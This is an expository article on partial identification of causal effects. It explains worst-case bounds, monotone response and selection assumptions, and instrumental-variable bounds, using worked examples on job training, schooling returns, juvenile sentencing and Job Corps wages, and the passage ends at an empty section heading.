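# Partial identification: bounding causal effects when the assumptions cannot be tested

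## What data cannot show about a causal effect

Partial identification is an approach in statistics and econometrics for questions that data and defensible assumptions cannot settle to a single number. The analyst reports the whole range of answers that remain possible, then asks which further assumptions would narrow the range and whether they are credible. The approach is important for causal questions, such as whether a drug lengthens life or a training course helps people find work. A person either takes the course or does not, so we cannot observe how the same person would have fared otherwise. Every estimate of a causal effect therefore rests partly on assumptions about outcomes that did not occur.

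### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Statisticians describe the problem using *potential outcomes*. Each person has an outcome with the treatment, Y(1), and an outcome without it, Y(0), and the treatment's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes occurs, and the other is *counterfactual*. If the outcome is whether a person has a job a year later, Y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so the mean of Y over a group is the share of the group with a job.

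Because individual effects cannot be observed, many studies aim to estimate the *average treatment effect*, or ATE: the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0) over a whole population. It compares outcomes if everyone got the treatment with outcomes if no one did. This notation assumes that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome, a condition that the econometrician Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls "individualistic" treatment. If trained people took jobs that untrained people would otherwise have got, an untrained person's outcome would depend on how many others took the course, and Y(0) would no longer be one number per person.

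Let D equal 1 for people who took the treatment and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share who took it. The population mean of Y(1) mixes the people who took the treatment with the people who did not, and so does the mean of Y(0). With E for a mean and a vertical bar for "among people with", the ATE comes out as four means:

$$
\text{ATE} = p\,E[Y(1)\mid D=1] + (1-p)\,\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid D=0]}_{\text{counterfactual}} - p\,\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{counterfactual}} - (1-p)\,E[Y(0)\mid D=0]
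$$

From ordinary records we can calculate the mean outcome of the treated with the treatment, the mean outcome of the untreated without it, and p. We cannot calculate the *counterfactual means* from any record. These are the mean outcome the untreated would have had with the treatment and the mean outcome the treated would have had without it.

### The training example

In an invented population, half of the people take a training course. A year later, 70% of the participants and 40% of the others have jobs. The organisers had invited a random half of the population, and 80% of the invited took part, compared with 20% of the uninvited. The job rates for participants and non-participants were the same in both halves. The invitation is useful only together with an assumption about how it affected people, so for now the analysis uses only the figures on participation and jobs.

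| Group | Share of population | Share with jobs if trained | Share with jobs if untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.5 | 0.70 | b (unknown) |
| Others | 0.5 | a (unknown) | 0.40 |

Putting the numbers into the formula gives

$$
\text{ATE} = 0.35 + 0.5a - 0.5b - 0.20 = 0.15 + 0.5(a-b).
$$

The raw difference between the two groups is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. To interpret it as the causal effect, an analyst has to assume that a is 0.70 and b is 0.40. This means that the people who stayed away would have done exactly as well with the course as the participants did, and that the participants would have done exactly as badly without it as the people who stayed away. Manski (1992) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that econometricians call this "exogenous" selection and some statisticians call it "ignorable" selection.

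Now suppose that the course has no effect. The people who signed up were more eager to find work, or had more experience, and 70% of them would have had jobs without it; 40% of the others would have had jobs with or without it. Then b is 0.70, a is 0.40, and the ATE is 0.15 + 0.5(−0.30) = 0. The participation and job figures are the same as before. The raw difference is always the sum of the course's effect on its participants (0.70 − b) and the difference in job rates that would have existed between the two groups without the course (b − 0.40), and the data determine only this sum.

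One real example is right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the heart of a seriously ill patient. Studies found that it raised deaths within 30 days, but they assumed no hidden differences between patients who had it and those who did not. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* reports that Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed for hidden differences of any kind, relied on a different assumption, and found either no effect or a protective one. Doctors tend to use the procedure when they are unsure how to treat a patient, so the two groups probably differ in ways the records miss.

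A randomised experiment removes the difficulty when everyone complies. If a coin toss determines who takes the course, the trained and the untrained differ only by chance, so each group can stand in for the other. In the training example, the organisers randomised the invitation, but people still chose whether to attend.

### More data do not help

Data can leave a causal effect uncertain for two different reasons. The first is *sampling error*, which comes from observing only part of the population. Suppose the figures of 70% and 40% come from a random sample of 1,000 people, 500 of them participants. The usual 95% margin on the difference of 0.30 is then about 0.06 either way. With 100,000 people it falls to about 0.006. The second is an *identification problem*, which would remain even if the sample were unlimited. However precisely the difference of 0.30 is measured, it is consistent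 with both a useless course and a very useful one. Manski (1992) points out that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make but allow no new kinds. New kinds need new knowledge about the population or a different way of collecting data.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949. He asked readers to imagine knowing the exact probability distribution that generates the observations, which is impossible from a finite sample, and to consider what would still be unknown.

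Polling offers a case where both kinds of error sit side by side in one formula. A pollster wants the share of people who favour a candidate, a fraction r of the sample answers, and nobody knows anything about the views of the rest. The sensible estimate counts the silent people as split half and half. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (2024) gives the largest possible mean square error of that estimate (the average squared distance from the truth), a result that Dominitz and Manski derived in 2017:

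$$
\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\frac{r^2}{N} + (1-r)^2\right]
$$

N is the number of people who answered. The term containing N shrinks as more people answer, and the other term stays the same. If three quarters of the sample answer, the square root of the expression is 0.1256 with 1,000 respondents and 0.1250 with infinitely many. Almost all of the possible error comes from people who did not answer, and the margin of sampling error that pollsters usually publish does not include that error.

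### Identified sets and the assumptions behind them

A quantity is *point identified* if unlimited data, combined with the assumptions, would determine its exact value. For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter and looked for assumptions strong enough to achieve point identification, often while admitting that they could not defend them well. The alternative is to accept that a quantity may be *partially identified*, meaning that unlimited data and the assumptions would narrow it to a set of more than one value that is still smaller than the range of logically possible values. This set is called the *identified set*, or identification region. When it is an interval, its *width* is the upper bound minus the lower bound.

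Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, worked through a small case. Researchers interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. Of 106 men they found 64, and 21 of those had a home. If all 42 missing men were still homeless, the share of men who had found a home was 21 out of 106, about 0.20. If all 42 had found homes, it was 63 out of 106, about 0.59. For women the range ran from 0.10 to 0.65, because more of them had disappeared. An analyst willing to assume that the missing men did as well as the others would report 21 out of 64, or 0.33, and the interval would vanish along with any sign that 42 men were unaccounted for. (The samples are tiny, so the ends of both ranges carry sampling error as well.)

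The bounds of 0.20 and 0.59 are *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. The interval from 0.10 to 0.70 would also contain the truth, but it is wider than necessary. The standard way to prove that a bound is sharp is to describe a possible population that fits the data and in which the quantity equals the bound. The two extreme assumptions about the missing men each describe such a population. Sharpness is a logical property and doesn't imply that the bounds are close together.

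Narrowing an identified set requires assumptions, which differ in how far data can check them. An *untestable* assumption concerns unobserved outcomes, and more data of the kind available could not confirm it. Participation and job records could neither confirm nor contradict exogenous selection. The unseen job rates could always equal the recorded ones, so the assumption fits every possible dataset of that kind.

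Other assumptions cannot be proved but are *refutable*, since some possible data would contradict them. Suppose the organisers assume that anyone who takes the course will have a job a year later. One jobless participant disproves this, and in the training example 30% of participants are jobless. If every participant had found work, the assumption would still be unproved, because the data would not show whether the people who stayed away would have found work had they taken the course. Manski makes a similar distinction in curve fitting. Data on people with 8 to 16 years of schooling can show that a straight line fits badly within that range, but not whether it fits at 20 years. Researchers whose lines agree within the range but differ beyond it cannot settle the disagreement without collecting data there. Passing a test is therefore weaker support than it seems when the conclusion depends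 on a part of the assumption that the test could not check.

### Where the idea came from

Ragnar Frisch's *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (1934) gave an early and well-known set of bounds for the slope between two variables that have an exact linear relationship but are measured with error. Predicting the second variable from the first by least squares gives a slope that is too flat, while predicting the first from the second and inverting the slope gives one that is too steep. Frisch showed that the true slope lies between them. If the measured variables have a correlation of 0.8, for instance, the slope in standardised units is between 0.8 and 1.25. He noted that the errors must be unrelated to each other and to the true values, and that without such conditions the slope could be anything. Aldrich, in *Reiersøl, Geary and the Idea of Instrumental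 Variables*, credits Corrado Gini with the same result and reports that some researchers continued to work with bounds while others looked for conditions that would fix a single value, which became the usual aim in econometrics.

Survey statisticians approached the problem separately. In 1950 the American Statistical Association appointed a committee to appraise the methods of Alfred Kinsey's *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male*. The committee's report, *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, 1953), suggested calculating how large the error of a survey estimate could be if nobody knew anything about why some people had not answered. Cochran wrote in 1977 that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a study of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, reached a similar conclusion. It calculated that with a quarter of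 the sample missing, a share of 0.5 among respondents could be anything from 0.375 to 0.625 in the full sample, and judged this range "too wide for most useful purposes". Manski disagreed in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989), arguing that researchers should report such bounds routinely. He blamed their long neglect partly on a "fixation" on point identification and partly on economists' habit of studying the logarithm of wages, which has no obvious upper limit and so allows no bound on its mean. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) extended the argument to causal effects, where Y(0) is missing for everyone who took the treatment, just as a survey answer is missing for everyone who did not respond.

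### The order of a bounding analysis

Manski advises first asking what the data alone can establish, and only then bringing in prior information. He adds assumptions one at a time, weakest first, in keeping with what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less believable. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* describes a colorectal cancer screening trial analysed in this way. With no assumptions, the bounds were too wide to show much about the benefit of screening. Under fairly reasonable assumptions, the researchers could say that screening everybody would have lowered the risk of cancer by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is a modest finding, but a health service can use it in budgeting.

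In the training example, the analyst starts with the bounds that follow only from the job rate lying between 0 and 1. The next steps are to add assumptions about the direction of the course's effect and of people's choices, use the random invitation, and consider how much to assume about the shape of the relations between variables. The analyst then uses evidence to limit how much participants and others may differ in hidden ways. The analyst allows for sampling error only after settling the identified set, then compares the width with what people knew beforehand and decides whether to offer the course.

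## Start with the widest bounds, then assume only directions

### Bounds from the data alone

In the training example the ATE is 0.15 + 0.5(a − b), where a is the job rate that non-participants would have had with the course and b is the rate that participants would have had without it. An analyst who wants to assume nothing about a and b still knows that a share lies between 0 and 1. The ATE is smallest when a is 0 and b is 1, so that no non-participant would have had a job after taking the course and every participant would have had one without it. It is largest when a is 1 and b is 0. Putting these values in gives

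$$
-0.35 \le \text{ATE} \le 0.65 .
$$

These are the *no-assumption bounds*, which economists also call worst-case or Manski bounds. Each end describes a population that would produce exactly the recorded figures, so the bounds are sharp. The same steps work for any outcome with a known lowest value L and highest value H. Write m₁ for the mean outcome of the treated and m₀ for the mean outcome of the untreated. Then

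$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lower bound} &= p\,m_1 + (1-p)L - pH - (1-p)m_0,\\
\text{upper bound} &= p\,m_1 + (1-p)H - pL - (1-p)m_0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound leaves (1 − p)(H − L) + p(H − L), which is H − L. The share of people who took the treatment cancels out, and so do both observed means. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the width is therefore always 1. Without data, the ATE could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range.

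Tabarrok (2008) points out in *Manski Bounds* that an interval of width 1 between −1 and 1 must contain zero, so data on treatments and outcomes alone can never establish whether a treatment helps or harms. Still, if the course had to raise the job rate by 70 percentage points to pay for itself, the organisers could cancel it without assuming anything about who signed up, because the upper bound is lower than that.

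An analyst has to add assumptions to narrow the widest bounds. The mildest useful ones specify the direction of a difference but not its size.

### Assuming that the treatment harms nobody

*Monotone treatment response* is the assumption that Y(1) is at least as large as Y(0) for every person. In the training example, this means that anyone who would have a job without the course would also have one after taking it. People who took the course and are jobless would therefore have been jobless without it, so b is at most 0.70. People who didn't take the course and have a job would also have one if they had taken it, so a is at least 0.40. The lower bound becomes 0.15 + 0.5(0.40 − 0.70) = 0. The upper bound stays at 0.65, because a = 1 and b = 0 still satisfy the assumption.

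The new lower bound follows directly from the assumption, because a course that harms nobody cannot have a negative average effect. The zero in a reported range of "0 to 0.65" is therefore not evidence that the course is harmless. Records of participation and jobs could not contradict the assumption either, because any such records are compatible with a course that made no difference to anyone, and that course would satisfy the assumption.

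Support for an assumed direction has to come from outside the data. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, argue that economic theory often supplies it. With everything else held fixed, theory predicts that consumers buy less of a product as its price rises and that a firm's output rises with its inputs. Human capital theory likewise predicts that a worker's wage rises with schooling.

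Theory gives less support for assuming monotone response to a training course, because time in a classroom is time away from work and from looking for work. Job Corps, a large American programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, houses most participants at a training centre for an average of about eight months. In a randomised evaluation in the 1990s, people with access to the programme earned less than the control group for about the first 80 weeks, and more after that (Lee 2009, *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*). Monotone response would therefore have been a false assumption for earnings one year after assignment. The average gain at four years is positive, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it, because some people could still have lost earnings.

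### Assuming who takes the treatment

Under *monotone treatment selection*, we assume that people who took the treatment would do at least as well on average as those who did not, whether both groups had it or neither did. In the example, this means the non-participants would have done no better with the course than the participants did, so a is at most 0.70. The participants would have done no worse without it than the non-participants did, so b is at least 0.40. The upper bound falls to 0.15 + 0.5(0.70 − 0.40) = 0.30, and the lower bound stays at −0.35.

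With only two treatments, the new upper bound always equals the raw difference between the groups, because substituting m₁ for the untreated group's unknown mean and m₀ for the treated group's reduces the formula to m₁ − m₀. Here that difference is 0.30, which an analyst who assumed exogenous selection would report as the effect. Monotone selection replaces the two equalities behind that estimate with inequalities, so 0.30 is only an upper bound.

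The monotone response assumption compares the same person in two situations, while the monotone selection assumption compares different people in the same situation. Manski and Pepper warn that a phrase such as "response is monotone" can mean either assumption, and that researchers who use it loosely may not have decided which one they are making.

Monotone selection is believable when the people who enrol are more eager or better prepared than the rest, a common worry about voluntary courses. It is wrong if a job centre fills the places with people who have been out of work longest. The inequalities then reverse, so a is at least 0.70, b is at most 0.40, and the ATE lies between 0.30 and 0.65. An analyst who knew this could conclude that the course helps and that the raw difference does not overstate its effect.

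The assumption can also fail when people choose whatever suits them best. Okumura and Usui (2014) raise this possibility for schooling in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*. In one well-known family of economic models, people differ in the kinds of skill they have and choose the level of schooling at which their skills pay most. If graduates had left school early, they might then have earned less than the people who did, because they would have been doing work they were bad at. In the training example, the participants might be people with few contacts in local firms who knew they would struggle without a certificate. Fewer than 40% of them would then have found jobs without the course, and b would be below its supposed minimum.

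When both assumptions hold, a and b both lie between 0.40 and 0.70.

| Assumption | a | b | ATE | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.35 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Monotone response | 0.40 to 1 | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Monotone selection | 0 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 1 | −0.35 to 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 |

At the lower end of the last row, the course has no effect and the whole raw difference comes from who signed up, while at the upper end the course causes all of it. The two assumptions together allow any split in between.

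Records of this kind could not contradict either assumption alone, but they could contradict the two together. Monotone selection requires the participants' job rate to be at least a, and monotone response requires a to be at least the non-participants' job rate. If 35% of participants and 40% of non-participants had jobs, no value of a would satisfy both, so at least one assumption would be false, but we could not tell which from the records. The actual rates of 70% and 40% pass this test, but they support the assumptions only weakly, because any rates would pass if participants did at least as well as non-participants.

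### The returns to schooling

The best-known use of the two assumptions together is to bound how much an extra year of education raises a person's wage. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (1998, published in *Econometrica* in 2000), Manski and Pepper studied white men in the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. The outcome is the log hourly wage, so a difference of 0.10 means a wage about 10% higher. Because log wages have no obvious upper limit, the no-assumption bounds are infinitely wide, and monotone response alone would still leave the upper bound infinite. The two assumptions together give finite bounds because every unknown mean then lies between two means that can be calculated from the survey.

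Okumura and Usui recomputed Manski and Pepper's bounds with the survey's data for 2000, on 1,280 white men in full-time work. Mean log wages rose with education, as the two assumptions together require:

| Schooling | Share of men | Mean log wage |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 years | 0.078 | 2.516 |
| 12 years (high school) | 0.423 | 2.727 |
| 13 to 15 years | 0.184 | 2.980 |
| 16 years (college) | 0.180 | 3.251 |
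| More than 16 years | 0.134 | 3.336 |

The most that four years of college could be worth is the highest average wage that all these men could have had with 16 years of schooling, minus the lowest they could have had with 12. With 16 years, the men with less schooling would have averaged at most 3.251, the mean of those who did stop at 16, by monotone selection. The men with more schooling would have averaged at most their own 3.336, by monotone response. Weighted by each group's share of the men, the highest average is 3.263. Under the same assumptions, with 12 years of schooling, the men who left earlier would have averaged at least their own 2.516, and everyone else at least 2.727, the mean of those who stopped at 12. The lowest average is therefore 2.711. The upper bound is 0.552, or 0.138 for each of the four years, and the lower bound is zero, by monotone response.

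Comparing college graduates directly with high-school graduates gives 0.131 a year, slightly less than the upper bound. The upper bound no longer equals the raw difference because there are now more than two levels of treatment, so the bound also depends on men in neither group. Early leavers, for instance, could have gained as much as the difference between 2.516 and 3.251.

Okumura and Usui cite a survey by the economist David Card in which linear regression estimates from earlier American studies range from 0.052 to 0.132 a year. All of them lie between 0 and 0.138, so the two direction assumptions cannot rule out any of them, although they do exclude returns of more than about 15% a year. To obtain an upper bound below the raw comparison, Okumura and Usui also had to make an assumption about the shape of the relation, that each further year of schooling adds no more than the one before.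 Monotone selection doesn't correct for men who misreport their schooling, and the sample excludes men without full-time work.

### Monotone instrumental variables

Monotone selection is one case of a more general idea. An ordinary instrument affects who is treated but is assumed to be unrelated to potential outcomes, as the random invitation to the training course might be. Researchers rarely agree that a proposed instrument meets this condition outside experiments. Manski and Pepper replaced it with a weaker one. Mean potential outcomes never fall as a *monotone instrumental variable* rises. For example, a researcher might assume that people with higher test scores have job prospects at least as good, on average, as people with lower scores, whether or not they take the course. Monotone selection is the case in which the variable is the treatment itself.

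An invented example shows how such a variable narrows the bounds. Suppose the no-assumption bounds on the share of people who would have jobs under a given treatment are 0.50 to 0.80 for low scorers and 0.30 to 0.70 for high scorers. If high scorers would do at least as well as low scorers, the high scorers' share is at least 0.50 and the low scorers' share is at most 0.70, so the bounds for both groups are 0.50 to 0.70. The analyst does this for each treatment, then averages over the groups to get bounds for the population.

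If instead the bounds were 0.30 to 0.70 for low scorers and 0.50 to 0.80 for high scorers, the assumption would change nothing, because the bounds already rise with the score. Assuming that the score is an ordinary instrument would still narrow both bounds to their overlap, 0.50 to 0.70, because the two groups would need to have the same share. The data could also refute the monotone instrument assumption, for example by showing that the low scorers' share is at least 0.75 and the high scorers' at most 0.60.

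Test scores are a natural candidate in the study of wages, and Manski and Pepper worked out when they qualify. The conditions are that employers pay more, other things equal, to workers they judge to be abler, that people with higher scores on the researcher's test tend to have higher ability in the employers' eyes, and that the other influences on wages are unrelated to both measures. Neither the employer nor the researcher has to measure ability accurately. These conditions are easy to accept, but they hardly narrowed the bounds in the schooling data, because the no-assumption bounds for men already rose almost steadily with their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Manski and Pepper obtained what they called "fairly tight bounds" only when they combined the test score with monotone response and monotone selection.

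Family income can also serve as a monotone instrument. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* assumes that a child's chance of poor health, with or without the free or subsidised meals, does not rise with reported family income. Income would not be credible as an ordinary instrument, because hardly anyone believes that it is unrelated to children's health. A monotone instrument requires only an assumption about the direction of that relation, which few people would dispute.

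### When the direction itself is in dispute

The direction is not always so clear. In *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, Manski and Nagin (1998) studied juvenile offenders in Utah to learn why researchers disagree about the size and even the sign of the effects of sentencing. According to Tabarrok's summary of their figures, courts in the early 1970s sent 11% of 13,197 young people to residential treatment and gave the rest other dispositions. Within two years, 77% of the residential group had reoffended, compared with 59% of the others. The outcome is reoffending, so a positive effect is harmful, and the raw difference of 0.18, if causal, would mean that residential treatment made matters worse. The no-assumption bounds run from −0.56 to 0.44.

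To go further, an analyst has to assume something about how the judges chose. One possible assumption is that they sent each offender wherever he or she was less likely to reoffend, and that their predictions were right on average. The residential group would then have reoffended at a rate of at least 0.77 elsewhere, and the others at a rate of at least 0.59 in residential treatment. In the best case for residential treatment, everyone in the residential group would have reoffended without it, and the others would have reoffended at the same rate with or without it. Sending everyone rather than no one would then lower the reoffending rate by 0.11 × 0.23, or about 0.03. In the worst case, all the others would have reoffended after residential treatment, and the residential group would have reoffended at the same rate elsewhere. Sending everyone rather than no one would then raise the rate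 by 0.89 × 0.41, or about 0.36.

In the rival account, which Manski and Nagin call skimming, judges sent the offenders with the worst prospects to residential treatment, whether or not it would help them. They might have wanted to punish these offenders, or to avoid blame if a high-risk offender went free and committed another crime. This is monotone selection applied to a bad outcome. The upper bound is therefore the raw difference, and the lower bound is the same as with the data alone, so residential treatment could do a great deal of good.

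Manski and Nagin also divided the offenders by how many times they had been in juvenile court before. They then added the assumption that offenders in different judicial districts would on average have responded alike. Because judges in different districts sentenced differently, this assumption makes the district an ordinary instrumental variable.

| Assumption | No earlier referral | One earlier referral | Two or more |
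|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| None | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.65 to 0.35 |
| Judges minimise reoffending | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| The same, with districts alike | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Judges send the highest risks | −0.48 to 0.09 | −0.65 to 0.07 | −0.65 to 0.02 |
| The same, with districts alike | −0.43 to 0.03 | −0.59 to −0.08 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

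With the assumption about districts, the two accounts of the judges lead to opposite conclusions. If judges minimised reoffending, residential treatment increased it in all three groups. If judges sent the highest-risk offenders to residential treatment, it reduced reoffending among those with an earlier referral and raised it by at most 0.03 among the rest. Both conclusions use the same records, so more records of the same kind would not show which account is right, but interviews with the judges or their written reasons for sentences might.

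The raw difference in the table is 0.18 for all offenders together but no more than 0.09 within any of the three groups, so the residential group must have contained a larger share of young people with long records, who reoffend more often. Judges were therefore sending higher-risk offenders to residential treatment, at least as measured by earlier referrals. This favours the skimming account but does not rule out the other, since judges who minimised reoffending could also have found that residential treatment worked best for repeat offenders.

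Both accounts could be true at once. For all offenders together, without the assumption about districts, the two intervals overlap between about −0.03 and 0.18. Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such an overlap an outer region, which certainly contains the true value but may be wider than the sharp bounds. Recalculating the bounds under both accounts gives an upper limit of 0.89 × 0.18, or 0.16, because the residential group can no longer have done better elsewhere than its own 0.77. When the assumption about districts is added, however, the intervals for the two accounts do not overlap in any of the three groups. Sampling error might explain the small gap between 0.03 and 0.06 in the first group, but the gaps in the other two are wider, so at least one of the three assumptions is probably false.

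### Missing wages in a randomised trial

Direction assumptions also help when treatment is randomly assigned but some outcomes are missing, as in the Job Corps evaluation. Access to the programme raised total earnings by about 12% in the fourth year. Lee wanted to know whether it also raised hourly wages, which would suggest that participants had learned something useful, or whether it only helped more of them into work. Wages exist only for people in work. Four years after random assignment, in week 208, 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had jobs. Although random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, it did not make the people with jobs in one group like the people with jobs in the other.

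The worst-case bounds for this problem come from the econometrician Joel Horowitz and Manski. The bounds replace each missing wage with the highest or lowest possible value. Lee used the average wage of the best-paid 5% or so as the highest and that of the worst-paid 5% as the lowest, which are 2.77 and 0.90 in logarithms. The upper bound gives every jobless person in the programme group the highest wage and every jobless person in the control group the lowest. The lower bound does the reverse. The effect on log wages lies between −0.746 and 0.802, so the programme might have more than doubled wages or halved them. The interval is so wide because about two fifths of each group had no wage, and each missing wage could take any value in a large range.

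Lee added the assumption that access to the programme affected employment in only one direction. It may have moved some people into work, but it kept nobody out of work who would otherwise have had a job. Under this assumption, everyone working in the control group would have a job either way, while some of those working in the programme group have a job only because of the programme. Their share of the programme group's workers can be calculated from the two employment rates as (0.61 − 0.57)/0.61, or 6.8% with unrounded figures.

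Nobody can tell which workers in the programme group make up the 6.8%, but the two extreme cases bound the effect. If they are the lowest paid, dropping the bottom 6.8% of wages leaves the people who would have worked anyway and gives their highest possible average wage. If they are the highest paid, dropping the top 6.8% gives the lowest possible average. Subtracting the control group's average wage from these averages gives an upper bound of 0.093 and a lower bound of −0.019. Lee proved that these bounds are sharp. The interval is 0.11 wide, a fourteenth of the worst-case width, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about the highest possible wage.

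The worst-case bounds apply to everybody in the trial, while Lee's apply only to people who would have a job with or without the programme. Even so, Lee's interval is narrow because it assumes that the programme affects employment in only one direction. Without that assumption, up to 39% of the population might have a job only without the programme, because that is the share of the programme group without work. Those people could make up 68% of the control group's workers (0.39/0.57). By the same reasoning, up to 70% of the programme group's workers might owe their jobs to the programme. To bound the effect for people who would work either way, an analyst would then have to trim about two thirds of the wages in both groups, whereas Lee trimmed 6.8% in one.

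The bounds therefore depend on the assumption that the programme kept no one out of work. Lee notes that it might have, since counsellors could have encouraged some participants to go on to further education. Employment rates alone cannot test this assumption. By week 90 the two groups' employment rates were almost identical, so there was almost nothing to trim, and the bounds were 0.042 and 0.043, although more than half of the people had no wage. But the rates would also be equal if the programme had moved one person in ten into work and another one in ten out of it. The workers in the two groups would then not be comparable, and the difference between their wages would not reliably measure the effect.

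Lee checked for this by comparing the workers in the two groups at week 90 on characteristics recorded before the trial, such as education, earlier employment and arrests. The two sets of workers should have differed if the programme had moved different kinds of people in and out of work, but a joint test found no significant difference (p = 0.85). The check would miss movement in both directions if the people moving in and the people moving out had similar backgrounds. It also applies only when the employment rates are equal, and they were not in week 208.

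Background characteristics can also tighten the bounds. Lee divided the sample into five groups by the wage predicted from each person's background, and trimmed within each group. The trimmed workers then cannot all be people with low predicted wages, and the bounds at week 208 narrowed by about a tenth, to −0.012 and 0.089.

Both versions of the interval include zero, but a programme that taught nothing should have lowered wages. The programme group had spent about 0.72 of a school year more in education and training than the control group, and had lost that much work experience. With wages growing by about 8% a year at that age, the loss should have lowered wages by about 0.058. This is below the lower bound, so the training probably did raise wages. The lower bound is also cautious, because it assumes that the people the programme brought into work were the best paid of all. In the Job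 Corps data, people whose backgrounds predict higher wages were more likely to have jobs, which suggests that those the programme brought into work were paid less than other workers.

Lee's bounds apply only to people who would work with or without the programme, and these may not be the right people to study. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, complains that researchers who cannot credibly estimate the effect that matters for policy often switch to one they can estimate, on a group defined by the treatment itself. Manski is criticising studies that report a single number for such a group, but part of the complaint also applies to Lee's bounds. An official deciding whether to expand the Job Corps cares about everyone who might enrol, including people who would find work only because of it. Lee replies that no one can observe what those people would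 earn without the programme, since they would have no job. For them the useful question is whether they work at all, which the trial measures directly.

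## Use an instrument, and compute the bounds by linear programming

So far, the analysis of the training example has not used the invitation. The invitation was random, so invited and uninvited people should differ only by chance in their prior characteristics and in the job rates they would have with and without the course. If the invitation also affected jobs only by drawing people into the course, it narrows the no-assumption bounds a good deal, without assumptions about the direction of the effect or who signs up.

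### What a valid instrument requires

Let Z equal 1 for invited people and 0 for the rest. A valid instrument must satisfy three conditions. It must change who takes the treatment, as the invitation does by raising participation from 20% to 80%. It must be independent of people's potential outcomes and of how they would respond to being invited or not, which randomisation guarantees. And it must affect the outcome only through the treatment, which economists call the *exclusion restriction*. Randomisation does not guarantee the last condition. If the letter of invitation had listed local firms that were hiring, it could have helped people who never attended the course.

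Growing up near a four-year college is a well-known instrument for the effect of college on wages. Cui, Kédagni and Wu (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, point out that a nearby college might also teach useful skills to people who never enrol. They dropped the exclusion restriction and bounded the effect of nearness on the wages of people who would not go to college wherever they grew up, more than 70% of the population. The bounds were 4.15% and 27.07%. The effect should be zero if the exclusion restriction holds, so either that restriction or one of the remaining assumptions fails. The instrument may also not be independent, because families choose where to live.

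Data can sometimes refute an instrument. In the training example, the two halves of the population divide as follows.

| | Trained, job | Trained, no job | Untrained, job | Untrained, no job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Uninvited | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

If the invitation is valid, both halves contain the same mix of people. At least 56% of the population would then have a job after the course, and at least 24% would not. Nobody can belong to both groups, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. The same holds for outcomes without the course. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, called this the *instrumental inequality*:

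$$
\max_z P(Y=1, D=d \mid Z=z) + \max_z P(Y=0, D=d \mid Z=z) \le 1, \qquad d = 0, 1.
$$

Both sums are 0.80 in the training example, so the invitation passes. It would have failed if 80% of the invited had trained and all of those trainees had found jobs, while 40% of the uninvited had trained and none of those trainees had found jobs. Passing is only weak evidence that the instrument is valid, because an invitation that directly raised the job rate by a few points would hardly change the sums, and the data would look just like those from a valid instrument.

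### Intersecting the bounds from the two halves

The analyst calculates worst-case bounds for each half separately. Among the invited, 56% trained and had jobs, and 20% stayed away. If those who stayed away had taken the course, all of them might have had jobs, or none, so the mean of Y(1) is between 0.56 and 0.76. Among the uninvited, 14% trained and had jobs and 80% stayed away, so the same calculation gives a wider range, from 0.14 to 0.94. The organisers chose whom to invite at random, so the mean of Y(1) is the same in both halves and must lie in both ranges.

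| | Mean of Y(1) | Mean of Y(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Invited half | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.08 to 0.88 |
| Uninvited half | 0.14 to 0.94 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Both | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

The smallest possible ATE is 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04, and the largest is 0.76 − 0.32 = 0.44. The width, 0.40, is the share of the invited who stayed away (20%) plus the share of the uninvited who came anyway (20%). If all of the invited and none of the uninvited had come, the width would be zero and the ATE would be point identified.

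Unlike the no-assumption bounds, this interval excludes zero, so the course helps on average. The direction assumptions narrow it further. Under monotone response, everyone in the invited half who has a job would also have one with the course, so the mean of Y(1) is at least that half's job rate, 0.56 + 0.08 = 0.64. By the same reasoning, the mean of Y(0) is at most the uninvited half's job rate of 0.46, which raises the lower bound to 0.64 − 0.46 = 0.18. Monotone selection caps the ATE at 0.30, as it did without the instrument. Together, the assumptions give an interval from 0.18 to 0.30, which is 0.12 wide.

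### The people whom the invitation moves

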